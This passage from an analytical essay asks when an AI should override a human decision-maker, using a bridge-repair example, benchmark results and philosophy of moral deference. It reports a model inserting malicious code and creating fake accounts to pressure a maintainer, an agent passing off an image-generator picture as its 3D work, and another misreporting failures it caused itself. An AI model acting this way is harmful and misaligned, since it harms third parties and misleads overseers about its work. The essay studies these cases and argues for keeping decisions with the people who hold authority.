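An AI can do most of the work well and still have a low pass rate. Suppose each project has ten components, all of which must satisfy the client, and failures are independent. An AI that gets each component right 69% of the time will pass on about 2.5% of projects, and one that gets each right 83% of the time will pass on about 16%. A moderate improvement in the parts could therefore account for the sixfold rise. Ten is only an illustrative number, but the same arithmetic means that a pass rate of 16% could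 climb quickly.

The work often came close to succeeding. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring around a different stone was much better than earlier systems' models, but it still looked unprofessional up close because the prongs that hold the stone were carelessly modeled. Another project required pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 delivered a picture attractive enough that a client who looked only at it would have thought the project a success. But it had made the picture with an image generator, and its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures.

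The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI. It set the AI judge's threshold so that its pass rate matched the human one on older models, then applied it to two newer models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33% for people. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. The center attributes the higher pass rates to the computer use that proper checking requires. A judge has to open the files in professional software and inspect them as a client would, and current agents are weakest at that sort of task. The same weakness that makes an AI fail at a job can therefore stop it from noticing the failure, so its confidence that its own decision is better than the manager's may be poor evidence that it is. Results did improve when a second AI acted as a critic,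 reviewing each piece of work and sending it back for revision.

The center also found that the AI agents' success rate did not fall on projects that took people longer. The agents finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, tasks that a professional does quickly.

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work, giving six models eleven tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

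The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that called for judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then treated these failures as a key discovery about what the models could do. Its calculation may have been correct, but it had not checked whether it had caused the failures itself. A works manager who received such a report about the bridge would have good reason to check how the AI had set up the analysis before believing the result.

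A month later, Epoch tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). But the test leans towards tasks AI can't yet do. Epoch had dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks once AI can do them, the remaining tasks will always make AI look weak.

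### Knowing that an act is harmful and doing it anyway

An AI can also make a sound judgment when asked and still fail to act on it. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt did no harm. The institute then recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

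The model could answer the question about harm correctly, but the answer did not govern what it did. The rules of combination in the last section leave this possibility out, because they assume that each judgment an AI is capable of making actually enters its decision. Let q be the chance that the AI judges a component correctly when asked, g the chance that this judgment governs what it does, and b the chance that it acts acceptably on that component when the judgment plays no part. The quality of the component in practice is then

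gq + (1 − g)b

Suppose an AI answers correctly 95% of the time but acts on its answer only 60% of the time, and when it doesn't, it behaves acceptably one time in five. Overall, it behaves acceptably 65% of the time. These figures only illustrate how large the gap can be, and nobody has measured them for Mythos 5.

The model may have reached a different judgment while working, rather than ignoring one it already had. In the middle of the task, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Either way, its answers to direct questions were a poor guide to its conduct, so the town can't find out whether an AI would take proper account of the dairy just by asking it whether cutting off a dairy would be bad.

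### Whole projects that went well

AI also does well on some whole projects. Whether such a success is evidence of good judgment depends on how much of the work people had already settled and how much a machine could check. This would apply, for example, if an AI moved a large program from one programming language to another.

A rewrite on this scale involves a huge number of technical choices, and a serious error in any of them can break the program. If there were only a thousand, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, then by the product rule the AI would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts. But programmers can test software automatically. If the tests caught 99 out of 100 errors and the AI fixed every error caught, the chance of a completely correct program would rise to about 90%.

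When an AI rewrites a program in a new language, other people have also settled the parts that are hardest to check. The old program determines what the new one should do, so the AI doesn't have to work out what users want. The new language's compiler may automatically reject many kinds of mistake. And somebody else has decided that the program is worth rewriting. A successful rewrite would be strong evidence of the AI's technical skill, but much weaker evidence that it would choose the right project.

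Law and finance offer fewer automatic checks than software does, but AI does well on some long tasks there. On APEX-Agents, a test of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, the best model scores 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. That is far above the best result on the Remote Labor Index, probably because the leading models on APEX-Agents are newer and the work depends less on drawing, sound and 3D design. It probably also helps that experts built the tasks for the test, and so had already decided what the job was and what a good answer should contain.

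Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a broader success. Its writers had early access to the model, gave it every practical task they could think of, and found that it could choose and train other models, and deploy and debug entire systems in one go. These are enthusiastic users' impressions, not controlled measurements, but the tasks included choosing an approach as well as carrying it out. Engineering also provides constant feedback, since it soon becomes obvious when a system doesn't run.

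Feedback and settled goals can't explain every success. Mollick has a tiny USB keyboard with a few keys that light up, and as far as he could tell, nobody had published instructions for reprogramming it. From a single prompt, Fable 5.2 worked out how to control the lights, knob and joystick, then wrote six games to suit them. It could test whether a key lit up, but not whether the games were fun. Mollick thought they were. It also made him a short film entirely in code, with no guidance beyond his first request, and he found creativity, judgment and playfulness in it. Mollick was the only judge, and people tend to share their most striking results. Still, the model that missed the dullness of its own literature course showed good taste elsewhere in the same set of trials. A principal can't simply class taste as a component where AI is weak, because the same AI may have it for one task and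 lack it for the next.

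## What it means to be better at facts, technique, local context or values

Being "better" means different things for different components of a decision, though the invented scores for the AI at the bridge, such as 0.99 for technique and 0.40 for local context, are all on one scale. An AI that is better at stress analysis gets more answers right, while one that is worse at local context usually hasn't been given some piece of information. People who call an AI "better at values" may mean any of three things, one of which is unrelated to getting answers right.

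### Facts and technique

We can compare two forecasters by checking their forecasts against what happens. Suppose the AI puts the chance of a hard frost in January at 70% and the works manager puts it at 40%. One January proves little, because a frost is compatible with a 40% forecast. Over many winters, we can score each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting a frost as 1 and no frost as 0. If the frost comes, the AI's penalty is 0.09 and the manager's is 0.36. If it doesn't, the AI's is 0.49 and the manager's is 0.16. The forecaster with the lower average penalty is better.

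We often don't have to wait to check technical work. A load test can confirm a stress analysis, and a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. When the evidence is this good, most people are happy to rely on the machine's answer. Schneier (2025), in *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, says that you would immediately choose an AI over a person if it were demonstrably better at diagnosing cancer. He expects other factual tasks to follow the same course as chess, where the best players were once people, then people working with computers, and now computers alone.

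Even here, counting errors doesn't always show who is better. Cox (2026) points out in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, an article about machines that make legal decisions, that reducing one kind of error often increases another. An AI that condemns fewer sound bridges may pass more weak ones. Which of two such analyses is better depends on how bad each kind of error would be, so even the technical part of a decision can involve a value judgment.

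### Local context

The classic account of local knowledge is Hayek's (1945) argument against central economic planning, *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek grants that a panel of well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, but he thinks almost everyone has an advantage over everyone else in knowing "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling the empty space on half-laden steamers. The shipper doesn't have to be cleverer than the experts, but he does have to know which ships have room this week. The manager has the same kind of advantage over the AI. If the town replaced her with a more brilliant engineer from elsewhere, it would lose what she knows about the dairy and the contractor.

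Hayek concludes that society can use such knowledge only if its holder makes the decisions that depend on it, or actively cooperates in them. An AI that consults the manager has her cooperation, but it may lose that cooperation if it overrides her, because she then has less reason to tell it things it might use against her decision.

Part of Hayek's argument depends on the methods of 1945, when central planners worked from statistics that lumped together things that differed in location and quality. In a table of three available contractors, the one who walks off jobs counts the same as the others. A language model can read a sentence about him, so this objection applies to it much less. Hayek also thought that the person on the spot needs information from outside, and he admired prices because they convey it so concisely. A manufacturer who uses tin needs to know that tin has become scarcer,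 but not why. The manager can likewise use a load limit from the AI without following the whole stress analysis.

The AI can learn some local context, such as the dairy's dependence on the bridge, by asking the manager, and it no longer has that weakness once the manager replies.

Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. The manager may be able to tell from a phone call that a contractor will finish late, but not be able to say how she knows. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) makes a similar point about swimming and riding a bicycle, which are difficult to learn from an explanation. The AI may never learn how the manager does it, but it can ask her whether she trusts a particular firm and use her judgment case by case.

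The hardest knowledge to get from the manager is what she doesn't realise is relevant. Suppose the dairy has bought new tankers whose axles are closer together. The manager has seen them but doesn't know that axle spacing affects the load on the girders. The AI knows that it does but has no reason to suspect that the tankers have changed, so neither of them mentions it. Broad questions, such as whether the traffic has changed recently, can reduce the problem, but no list of questions is sure to be complete.

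There is some evidence that models ask sensible questions. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), people judged which of two answers to a moral problem better identified further information that might matter. In the first experiment, four of the six models did better than lay people and none did worse. But the judges could only say whether a question looked useful, not whether it would have uncovered the new tankers.

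An AI may also be unable to tell when it lacks local context. A missing fact usually leaves no trace, unlike a mistake in a stress calculation, which can produce two figures that don't agree. A file that omits the council's telephone call looks just like one from a town where nobody made such a call. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time when its file contains everything that matters and 40% of the time when it doesn't, and three files in ten are incomplete. It is then right about 79% of the time overall, although each file on its own seems to justify 95% confidence. The AI can't pick out the incomplete files, but it can learn from past cases how often they occur and lower its confidence accordingly.

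The manager's disagreement helps to identify the cases where the file is incomplete. Suppose she objects to the AI's plan in eight out of ten of those cases, but in only one out of ten where the file is complete. Her objection then raises the chance that the file is incomplete from 30% to 77%. If her objection gives no other evidence about whether the AI is right, the AI's chance of being right falls to about 52%. Its average record therefore overstates its accuracy in the cases where it might override her.

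Cox discusses a similar problem with self-driving cars. Drivers learn not to swerve for squirrels, but the rule fails for kangaroos, which a car's designers may never have considered. Defenders of self-driving cars reply that kangaroos are rare, and that a car unable to cope with them may still be safer overall than a human driver. This is a good reason to buy the car, but a much weaker reason for the car to ignore a passenger shouting that there is a kangaroo in the road.

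### Three meanings of "better at values"

The manager has to decide how bad a closure would be compared with the cost of the repair. An AI might be better than she is at this part of the decision in three senses.

| Meaning | What would settle whether the AI is better | At the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what the principal wants | Her own answers and choices | The AI predicts that she would rather delay the library roof than risk cutting off the dairy. |
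| Knowing what is morally right | Moral argument, with no agreed list of correct answers | The AI concludes that the town ought not to leave one family stranded to save money for everyone else. |
| Having the standing to decide | Office, law or consent | The council put the manager in charge of the repair budget, and did not put the AI in charge of it. |

A prediction of what the manager wants is a testable factual claim about her. The AI might predict this better than she does, for instance because it has a record of how much she regretted the last closure. But an accurate prediction of somebody's values isn't necessarily a sound moral judgment. Kilov and colleagues compare predicting values to predicting how people answer mathematical questions. A perfect predictor of those answers would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

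Some attempts to build moral advisers have confused the two. Researchers trained a system called Delphi on a large collection of people's moral judgments. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, critics objected that its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment, when it only represented the judgments of the narrow group of people in its data. An earlier system, MedEthEx, learned from a medical ethicist who rated possible responses to a case against four duties and then said which response was right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that MedEthEx couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only approximate the advice of the one who trained it. Even a perfect imitation of that ethicist wouldn't show who was right if another ethicist disagreed.

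Sometimes there is nothing definite to predict. Cox calls not knowing what one ought to do "normative uncertainty", and it can persist even when all the facts are known. The manager may know exactly what a closure would do to the dairy and still be unsure how much one family's hardship should count against keeping a library dry for thousands of people. Some engineers now design machines that start out uncertain about what a person wants, act cautiously and ask questions. Cox likes this approach but warns against inferring people's aims from their behaviour, because what we do often differs from what we consciously aim for, let alone from what we ought to aim for.

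### Moral expertise and moral deference

If the AI knew better than the manager what was right, should she simply take its word? Philosophers have argued about the same question between people. In an example from Hills, you wonder whether it is permissible to eat meat. Nobody minds if you trust a friend about whether animals can suffer, but it seems odd to conclude that eating them is wrong just because your friend says so. In *Why don't we trust Moral Testimony?*, Andow confirmed empirically that people think differently about testimony on moral and descriptive matters.

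Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* and McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference*, both from 2009, are central to the dispute. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, both hold that moral deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. An action has moral worth in this sense if it is right and the person does it for the right reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because somebody told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right.

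Hills thinks the shopkeeper lacks moral understanding, which she treats as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an action is right can follow an explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. People usually acquire these abilities through practice and can't get them just by being told which action is right. She doesn't object to advice that the listener assesses critically, and she accepts that people with poor moral judgment may do better to follow someone else's.

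Her survey also covers arguments for relying on moral advice. Karen Jones describes Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism and racism but is bad at recognising them. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that certain men are sexist, even if he can't see why. Markovits compares moral advice to medical advice. A patient who takes a medicine because her doctor recommends it has a good reason to take it, so perhaps a person who relies on good moral advice is also acting for good reasons. Sliwa thinks some of the standard examples mislead us because they involve people who don't know that it is wrong to kill the innocent. Their ignorance is alarming, but they do nothing wrong by asking for advice.

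In the bridge case, the argument from moral worth seems to have limited force. The dairy farmer cares whether the road stays open, and probably cares very little whether the manager fully grasped the reasons she acted on. The argument still gives the manager a reason to ask the AI for an explanation instead of a verdict, particularly if she will face similar decisions again. But even the philosophers who favour deference are defending a person's choice to trust somebody, as when Peter decides to believe the women. If the AI books the contractor against the manager's wishes, she hasn't deferred to it.

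### How well do language models judge?

Many studies of AI moral judgment measure how good people think it is. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, without telling them which were which. A high rating shows that readers found the reasoning good, but they may have been responding to its fluency.

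Kilov and colleagues went further and divided moral reasoning into parts. Their first experiment used twelve short moral problems from earlier research, and 590 people compared answers in pairs. All six models did at least as well as lay people on every part. The second experiment used new problems that mixed the important details with irrelevant ones, and three of the six models were worse than lay people at spotting what mattered. The researchers estimated that, when judging this skill, people would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time in the first experiment, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's about 41% of the time in the second.

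This looks like the bridge problem again, since real decisions don't come with the relevant facts already picked out. But the human answer used for each problem was the best of several, so the models were competing with better than average lay people. The models are also old by now. Perhaps most surprisingly, the judges rated professional philosophers no higher than the lay people, which suggests either that philosophical training helps little with everyday problems or that these judges couldn't recognise the help it gives.

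Other researchers compare a model's verdicts with those of most people, although the majority can be wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), the three best models matched the human majority in about 88% to 89% of cases, but they relied on different moral grounds. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) examines 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum. Ten values accounted for 81.6% of the values that models mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people. A model could therefore agree with the manager about nine bridges and disagree about the tenth because she gives weight to something it rarely considers.

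*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) is the most optimistic recent study. It uses MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Three leading models scored only about 70% when they wrote ordinary answers. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists themselves, the models' lists covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. In a larger comparison of eleven models, the models raised more than twice as many points that the philosophers had missed as the reverse. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's own rule about generality, and that correcting those lists raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

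This is good evidence that models don't overlook many moral considerations, but weaker evidence that they weigh them well. A very small model, LLaMA 3.2 3B, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, although it scored only 54% for its ordinary answers. If such a weak model can produce a nearly complete list, producing one doesn't take much moral judgment. Zhu and Lazar regard weighing considerations and reaching a recommendation as more advanced than listing them. Anyone could list the dairy, the drivers' safety and the library roof, but it is hard for the manager to decide how much each should count.

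We can sometimes detect moral errors without knowing the right answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the moral conflict the same while changing how the story was told and how the question was asked. How the question was asked affected the verdict, and often whether the model blamed or excused the narrator. If a yes-or-no verdict changes when nothing morally relevant has changed, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A model that reverses itself in a fifth of cases is therefore wrong in at least a tenth of its verdicts across the two versions. We can conclude much less from consistent verdicts, because a model can give the same wrong answer to both versions.

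Researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities argue in *Nature* that current tests don't prove moral competence, according to the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of them works. That seems right, but it doesn't show that models lack such competence. The AI may well be a better moral judge than the manager, particularly now that newer models have replaced the ones in these studies. However, nobody can currently measure its moral accuracy the way an engineer can check its stress analysis.

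### Whose judgment it is

Schneier expects that fundamental value judgments "will likely remain our domain". He says that a question such as the proper immigration policy has no single right answer, because the answer depends on what a society values. He can imagine machines applying rules that people have made and referring the hard cases back to people.

The absence of a right answer can't justify human control by itself. If no policy is more correct than another, neither an AI nor people can be more correct about which to choose. The case for human control also needs the claim that people, rather than an AI, have the standing to settle these questions.

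Cox describes legal thinkers she calls machinists, including Aziz Huq and Cary Coglianese, who resist such claims. They argue that the usual objections to machine decisions support a right to a better decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. If a machine is biased, its makers should fix it, and human officials can be biased too. People have also built their own judgments into the machine before it decides its first case. On this view, the limits on what machines should decide are technical. Huq made an exception in 2020 for morally charged decisions, but Cox thinks this exception rested partly on what machines couldn't do at the time. Now that they can produce passable moral reasoning, it looks weaker.

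Her own reply is that a right to a better decision is little comfort when we don't know what "better" means. Nor can we just pick the standard we find most plausible and build it in, because that ignores how much is at stake if we are wrong. Suppose the manager is 60% confident in a view on which waiting is slightly better, by 1 unit, and 40% confident in a view on which waiting is much worse, by 10 units. If she picks the likelier view, she waits. If she weighs both, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4, so she should repair. (This assumes that we can measure both views on the same scale, which is itself debatable.)

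Cox would ask how much we should settle in advance. Drivers need general rules because they have no time to deliberate, but courts exist partly to decide hard cases one at a time. A machine that stops to ask can leave more of the choice open, and it can help people notice where their principles conflict. Cox's argument is a good reason not to certify an AI as better at values, but it doesn't justify giving the decision to the manager, who is uncertain too.

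Standing does explain it because, as Estlund argued, knowing best doesn't by itself put anyone in charge. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* notes that a boss may give orders to an employee when the reverse would be inappropriate. A pollster who could predict every vote perfectly would still have no right to cast them. The council gave the manager the repair budget, and the AI doesn't gain control of it by being good at predicting her decisions or at moral argument.

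Her standing has limits. She may choose between the bridge and the library, but she has no right to send lorries over girders she knows will fail. Even if she exceeds her powers, they don't necessarily pass to the AI, since the council or a court may be the proper body to step in. Standing may also depend partly on competence, as it does in Joseph Raz's theory of authority.

But if the manager has the right to decide the value component, greater accuracy cannot make the AI better at it in the sense that matters for override. The AI can become better at predicting her choice, but if she then chooses something else, its prediction was wrong. It can also become better at moral argument, which gives her a reason to listen and perhaps to change her mind. The AI's invented score of 0.95 for values, against her 0.80, could stand for either ability, and even with a score of 1 the choice between the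 bridge and the library would still be hers.

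## Splitting a decision into parts, and whether facts and values come apart

The AI is the better judge of the girders, and the choice between the bridge and the library belongs to the works manager. The obvious solution is decomposition, which means splitting the decision into components, having different people or machines judge them separately, and recombining the answers. Decision analysts have a standard way of doing this. It works best when the factual components are separable from the value judgments, and several philosophers of science think that in practice they aren't.

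### The procedure

Winsberg (2024), in *Managing Values in Science*, quotes the philosopher Carl Hempel on what the calculation needs. One input is factual: the available options, their possible outcomes and, if possible, the probability of each outcome. The other is a set of values for those outcomes. Hempel thought it made no sense to ask which option was best until somebody had supplied both. The procedure has five steps:

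1. List the options and the outcomes that each could lead to.
2. Give each outcome a probability under each option.
3. Give each outcome a value, with all the values on one scale.
4. For each option, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.
5. Change each input in turn to see which changes would make a different option best.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, works through the first four steps for somebody who wants to skate on a frozen lake. The skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to give way, and a soaking would be as bad as an afternoon's skating would be good. Trying the ice scores 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3 and staying on the bank scores 0, so the skater should try it. Doubling all the values wouldn't change the decision, because only their relative sizes matter. The manager therefore only has to compare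 the dairy's hardship with the other harms on the list, not put a price on it.

At the bridge, suppose that postponing the library roof counts as 10 points of harm, a half-finished repair that cuts off the dairy for months as 60, and a sudden closure in winter as 100. The AI calculates that the chance of a sudden closure is 30% if the town waits. It knows nothing in particular about the contractor, so it assumes the 5% chance of abandoning the job that would be typical of such firms. The expected harms are:

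- Repair now: 10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13
- Wait: 0.30 × 100 = 30

The AI recommends repair. But the manager knows that this firm walked off its last job for the town, and she puts the chance at 50%. Repairing now then scores 10 + 0.50 × 60 = 40, which is worse than waiting. She also suggests allowing only lighter loads, including half-full tankers, until a better firm can do the repair in spring, an option the AI had missed. The dairy's extra trips count as 8 points of harm, and the AI calculates that lighter loads would cut the chance of a sudden closure to 10%. This option scores 8 + 0.10 × 100 = 18, the best of the three. The recommendation has changed from repair to waiting to lighter loads, while the AI's original stress analysis has stayed the same.

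The fifth step, sensitivity analysis, shows which of the remaining disagreements matter.

| Input | Figure used | When another option becomes best |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the contractor abandons the job | 50% | Below about 13%, repair now |
| Chance of a sudden closure if the town waits | 30% | Below 18%, wait |
| Chance of a sudden closure with lighter loads | 10% | Above 22%, wait |
| Harm of a sudden closure | 100 | Below 40, wait; above 320, repair now |
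| Harm of a half-finished repair | 60 | Below 16, repair now |
| Harm of the dairy's extra trips | 8 | Above 20, wait |
| Harm of postponing the library roof | 10 | Never |

The last row shows that the council may not need to argue about how much the leaking roof matters. Even if nobody minded the leak at all, repairing the bridge now would still score 30 and rank below the lighter loads.

Researchers do the same with much larger models. Winsberg describes a model of the effects of a minimum alcohol price in South Africa. The modellers assumed that homebrew would replace 30% of the alcohol drinkers gave up, then varied that figure from 0% to 100%.

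Changing one input at a time can be misleading. The manager could lower the chance of a closure to 22%, or lower its harm to 60 points, and the lighter loads would still be best. If she did both, waiting would be best, with an expected harm of 13.2 points against 14 for the lighter loads. The procedure also can't reveal an option or an outcome that nobody has listed.

### The Denver bullets

The best-known attempt to separate facts from values in a real dispute was about police ammunition. Hammond and Adelman reported it in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment* (1976), and *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) also describes it. In 1974, the Denver police decided to replace their round-nosed bullets, which they thought too often failed to stop a wounded person from shooting back. The chief recommended a hollow-point bullet,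 claiming that it flattened on impact and so was less likely to pass through its target or ricochet. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups, said that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets, which caused worse injuries.

Both sides appealed to ballistics experts, and the public hearings became an argument about the merits of particular bullets. Hammond and Adelman thought that the policy makers were judging ballistics without the necessary expertise, while the ballistics experts were making policy and doing it poorly. They first found out from the policy makers that three qualities of a bullet mattered: how well it stopped people, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each quality, without having to say which one the police should use. Hammond and Adelman combined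 the ratings, giving the three qualities equal weight. The bullet they identified this way stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was also less likely to injure them or threaten bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it.

This was a success, but an easier case than it looks. The new bullet beat the old one on every quality, so any positive weights would have ranked it above the old one. The weights could affect only the choice among the new bullets. Equal weights were not neutral either, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. Giving each quality a third of the weight therefore put about two thirds of it on whatever those two had in common.

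Somebody also had to decide what counted as a "serious" injury before the experts could rate its probability. In *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science*, Lewens discusses one way to accommodate this, in which values help shape concepts and scientists then test well-defined hypotheses that use those concepts. He doubts that this keeps values out of the testing in every science, and uses a case from conservation biology to suggest that values can return as part of the evidence.

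One lesson Adelman later drew from the study is that a policy needs a third kind of judgment, which integrates the factual and value judgments into a decision. Adelman wanted technical experts to be responsible for the facts and policy makers for the values, with an explicit method for combining the two. This division of responsibility doesn't settle whether each party should also have the final say on its own part.

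### Does splitting a question give a better answer?

Nobody knows whether the people of Denver would have chosen the same bullet after another month of hearings. Psychologists have tested decomposition more rigorously by asking people to estimate quantities whose true values can be checked.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Some people estimated the quantity directly. Others estimated several components that multiply to give the answer. The researchers measured accuracy by the error ratio, so an answer that was twice or half the true figure had a ratio of 2. The table shows the geometric means of these ratios.

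| Quantity (United States unless stated) | Direct estimate | Decomposed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 |
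| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat produced in the world per year | 45.71 | 6.92 |

The last six quantities are in the millions or more, and decomposition improved the estimates for five of them, sometimes enormously. It worsened the estimates for three of the four smaller quantities. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but the estimates clearly improved for area, accidents, wheat and the coin, and clearly got worse for Argentine immigrants.

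MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted the pattern for large numbers, because most people have little feel for them. Researchers have trouble with them too. A misprint in a 1975 paper by Armstrong and colleagues changed 66.5 million cards sent to a radio station to 66.5 billion, and later papers repeated the figure without questioning it.

We can state the condition for success more exactly. Errors in a product add up on a logarithmic scale. If the errors in two components have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ on that scale, and correlation ρ, the variance of the error in the product is

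σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Decomposition reduces the spread of the errors only if the combined variance of the component estimates is smaller than the variance of a direct estimate. People therefore have to know the components better than they know the whole, and their errors mustn't all be in the same direction. Two estimates that are each 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high. The Argentine problem didn't meet the first condition, because people disagreed as much about each component as about the total. The answer at the 75th percentile was ten times the answer at the 25th among people who estimated the total directly, and about 140 times among those who decomposed the problem.

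The manager might do well to break her estimate of the total weight that has crossed the bridge since it opened into parts, because the number is enormous and nobody has an intuitive sense of it. She should probably estimate the number of tankers next month directly, since she already has a good idea of it.

Splitting a task also doesn't make people more realistic about how much they don't know. Connolly and Dean (1997), in *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, asked advanced programming students to give a distribution of possible times they would take to complete software projects and the separate parts of those projects. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of their distributions, where only about 2% should have. Estimating the parts separately didn't help, and neither did training, but a procedure that encouraged the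 students to set generous upper and lower limits did.

This weakens the fifth step of the procedure, because a sensitivity analysis is only as reliable as the ranges that go into it. If the AI is sure that the chance of a closure lies between 25% and 35%, but the justified range is 10% to 60%, it will wrongly conclude that its stress analysis can't change the decision.

Forecasters also often break a yes-or-no event into a chain of steps, estimate the chance of each step given the earlier ones, and multiply the estimates. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a review posted on an internet forum, found almost no direct evidence that this improves forecasts. It relies on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, which found surprisingly little research comparing decomposed forecasts with whole ones. The survey's positive results mostly concern time series, where decomposition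 can mean separating a trend from seasonal variation, which is quite different from multiplying probabilities. The survey also cites Goodwin and Wright's warning that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the separate judgments are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many that people tire of making them. A reader of the review added that people who decompose a question probably think about it for longer, so even a positive result might only show the benefit of the extra effort.

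This is a reason to doubt that the manager would decide better just by estimating more components. But the experiments asked one person to judge all the components, so they can't measure the main advantage of splitting the bridge decision, which is that the AI knows about girders and the manager knows about contractors.

### A language model proposes the parts

In recent work, a language model proposes the decomposition. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) describes a scheme for finding the causes of a complicated situation. The model proposes several combinations of causes, and domain experts adjust a number between −1 and 1 for each pair, which represents how strongly the two causes reinforce or weaken each other. The institution responsible for the decision then sets a threshold, τ, and nobody treats an explanation as settled until its score passes τ. The threshold should be high when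 a mistake would have very serious consequences.

Suppose the bridge has started to sag. The cause may be corrosion in the girders, a sinking pier, or both, each making the other worse. If no explanation passes the threshold, the system gives the manager all three instead of picking the leading one. It also tells her how plausible each is and what evidence would decide between them, such as a survey of the pier. She may be able to act before she knows the cause, because keeping heavy lorries off the bridge makes sense whichever explanation is right.

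Pareschi's worked examples from epidemiology and cyber security illustrate the method but don't test whether people decide better with it. The method also depends on a prepared library of possible causes. If the true cause isn't in the library, and no combination of the listed causes amounts to it, the model won't propose it.

Separating the score from the threshold is the most useful feature for the bridge decision. The model can be excellent at finding explanations without deciding how sure the town needs to be. Ordinary technical advice often hides that decision.

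### The threshold inside "safe"

Suppose the AI reports that the bridge is safe for lorries this winter, based on an analysis that gives a 0.4% chance that a girder will fail under a lorry. The report sounds purely technical, so the manager may feel she has no business disagreeing. But is a bridge with that chance of failure safe?

Let p be the chance of failure, F the harm if a girder fails under a lorry, and C the harm of closing the bridge to lorries for the winter. Keeping it open has an expected harm of pF, so it is the better choice only if

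p < C / F

If a failure would be 100 times as bad as a closure, the threshold is 1%, and a bridge with a 0.4% chance of failure is safe enough. If a failure would be 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1% and the bridge should close. Both verdicts follow from the same stress analysis. An AI that calls the bridge safe at 0.4%, and means that lorries may use it, has in effect decided that a failure would be less than 250 times as bad as a closure. Nobody asked it to make that judgment, and its skill at stress analysis doesn't help it do so.

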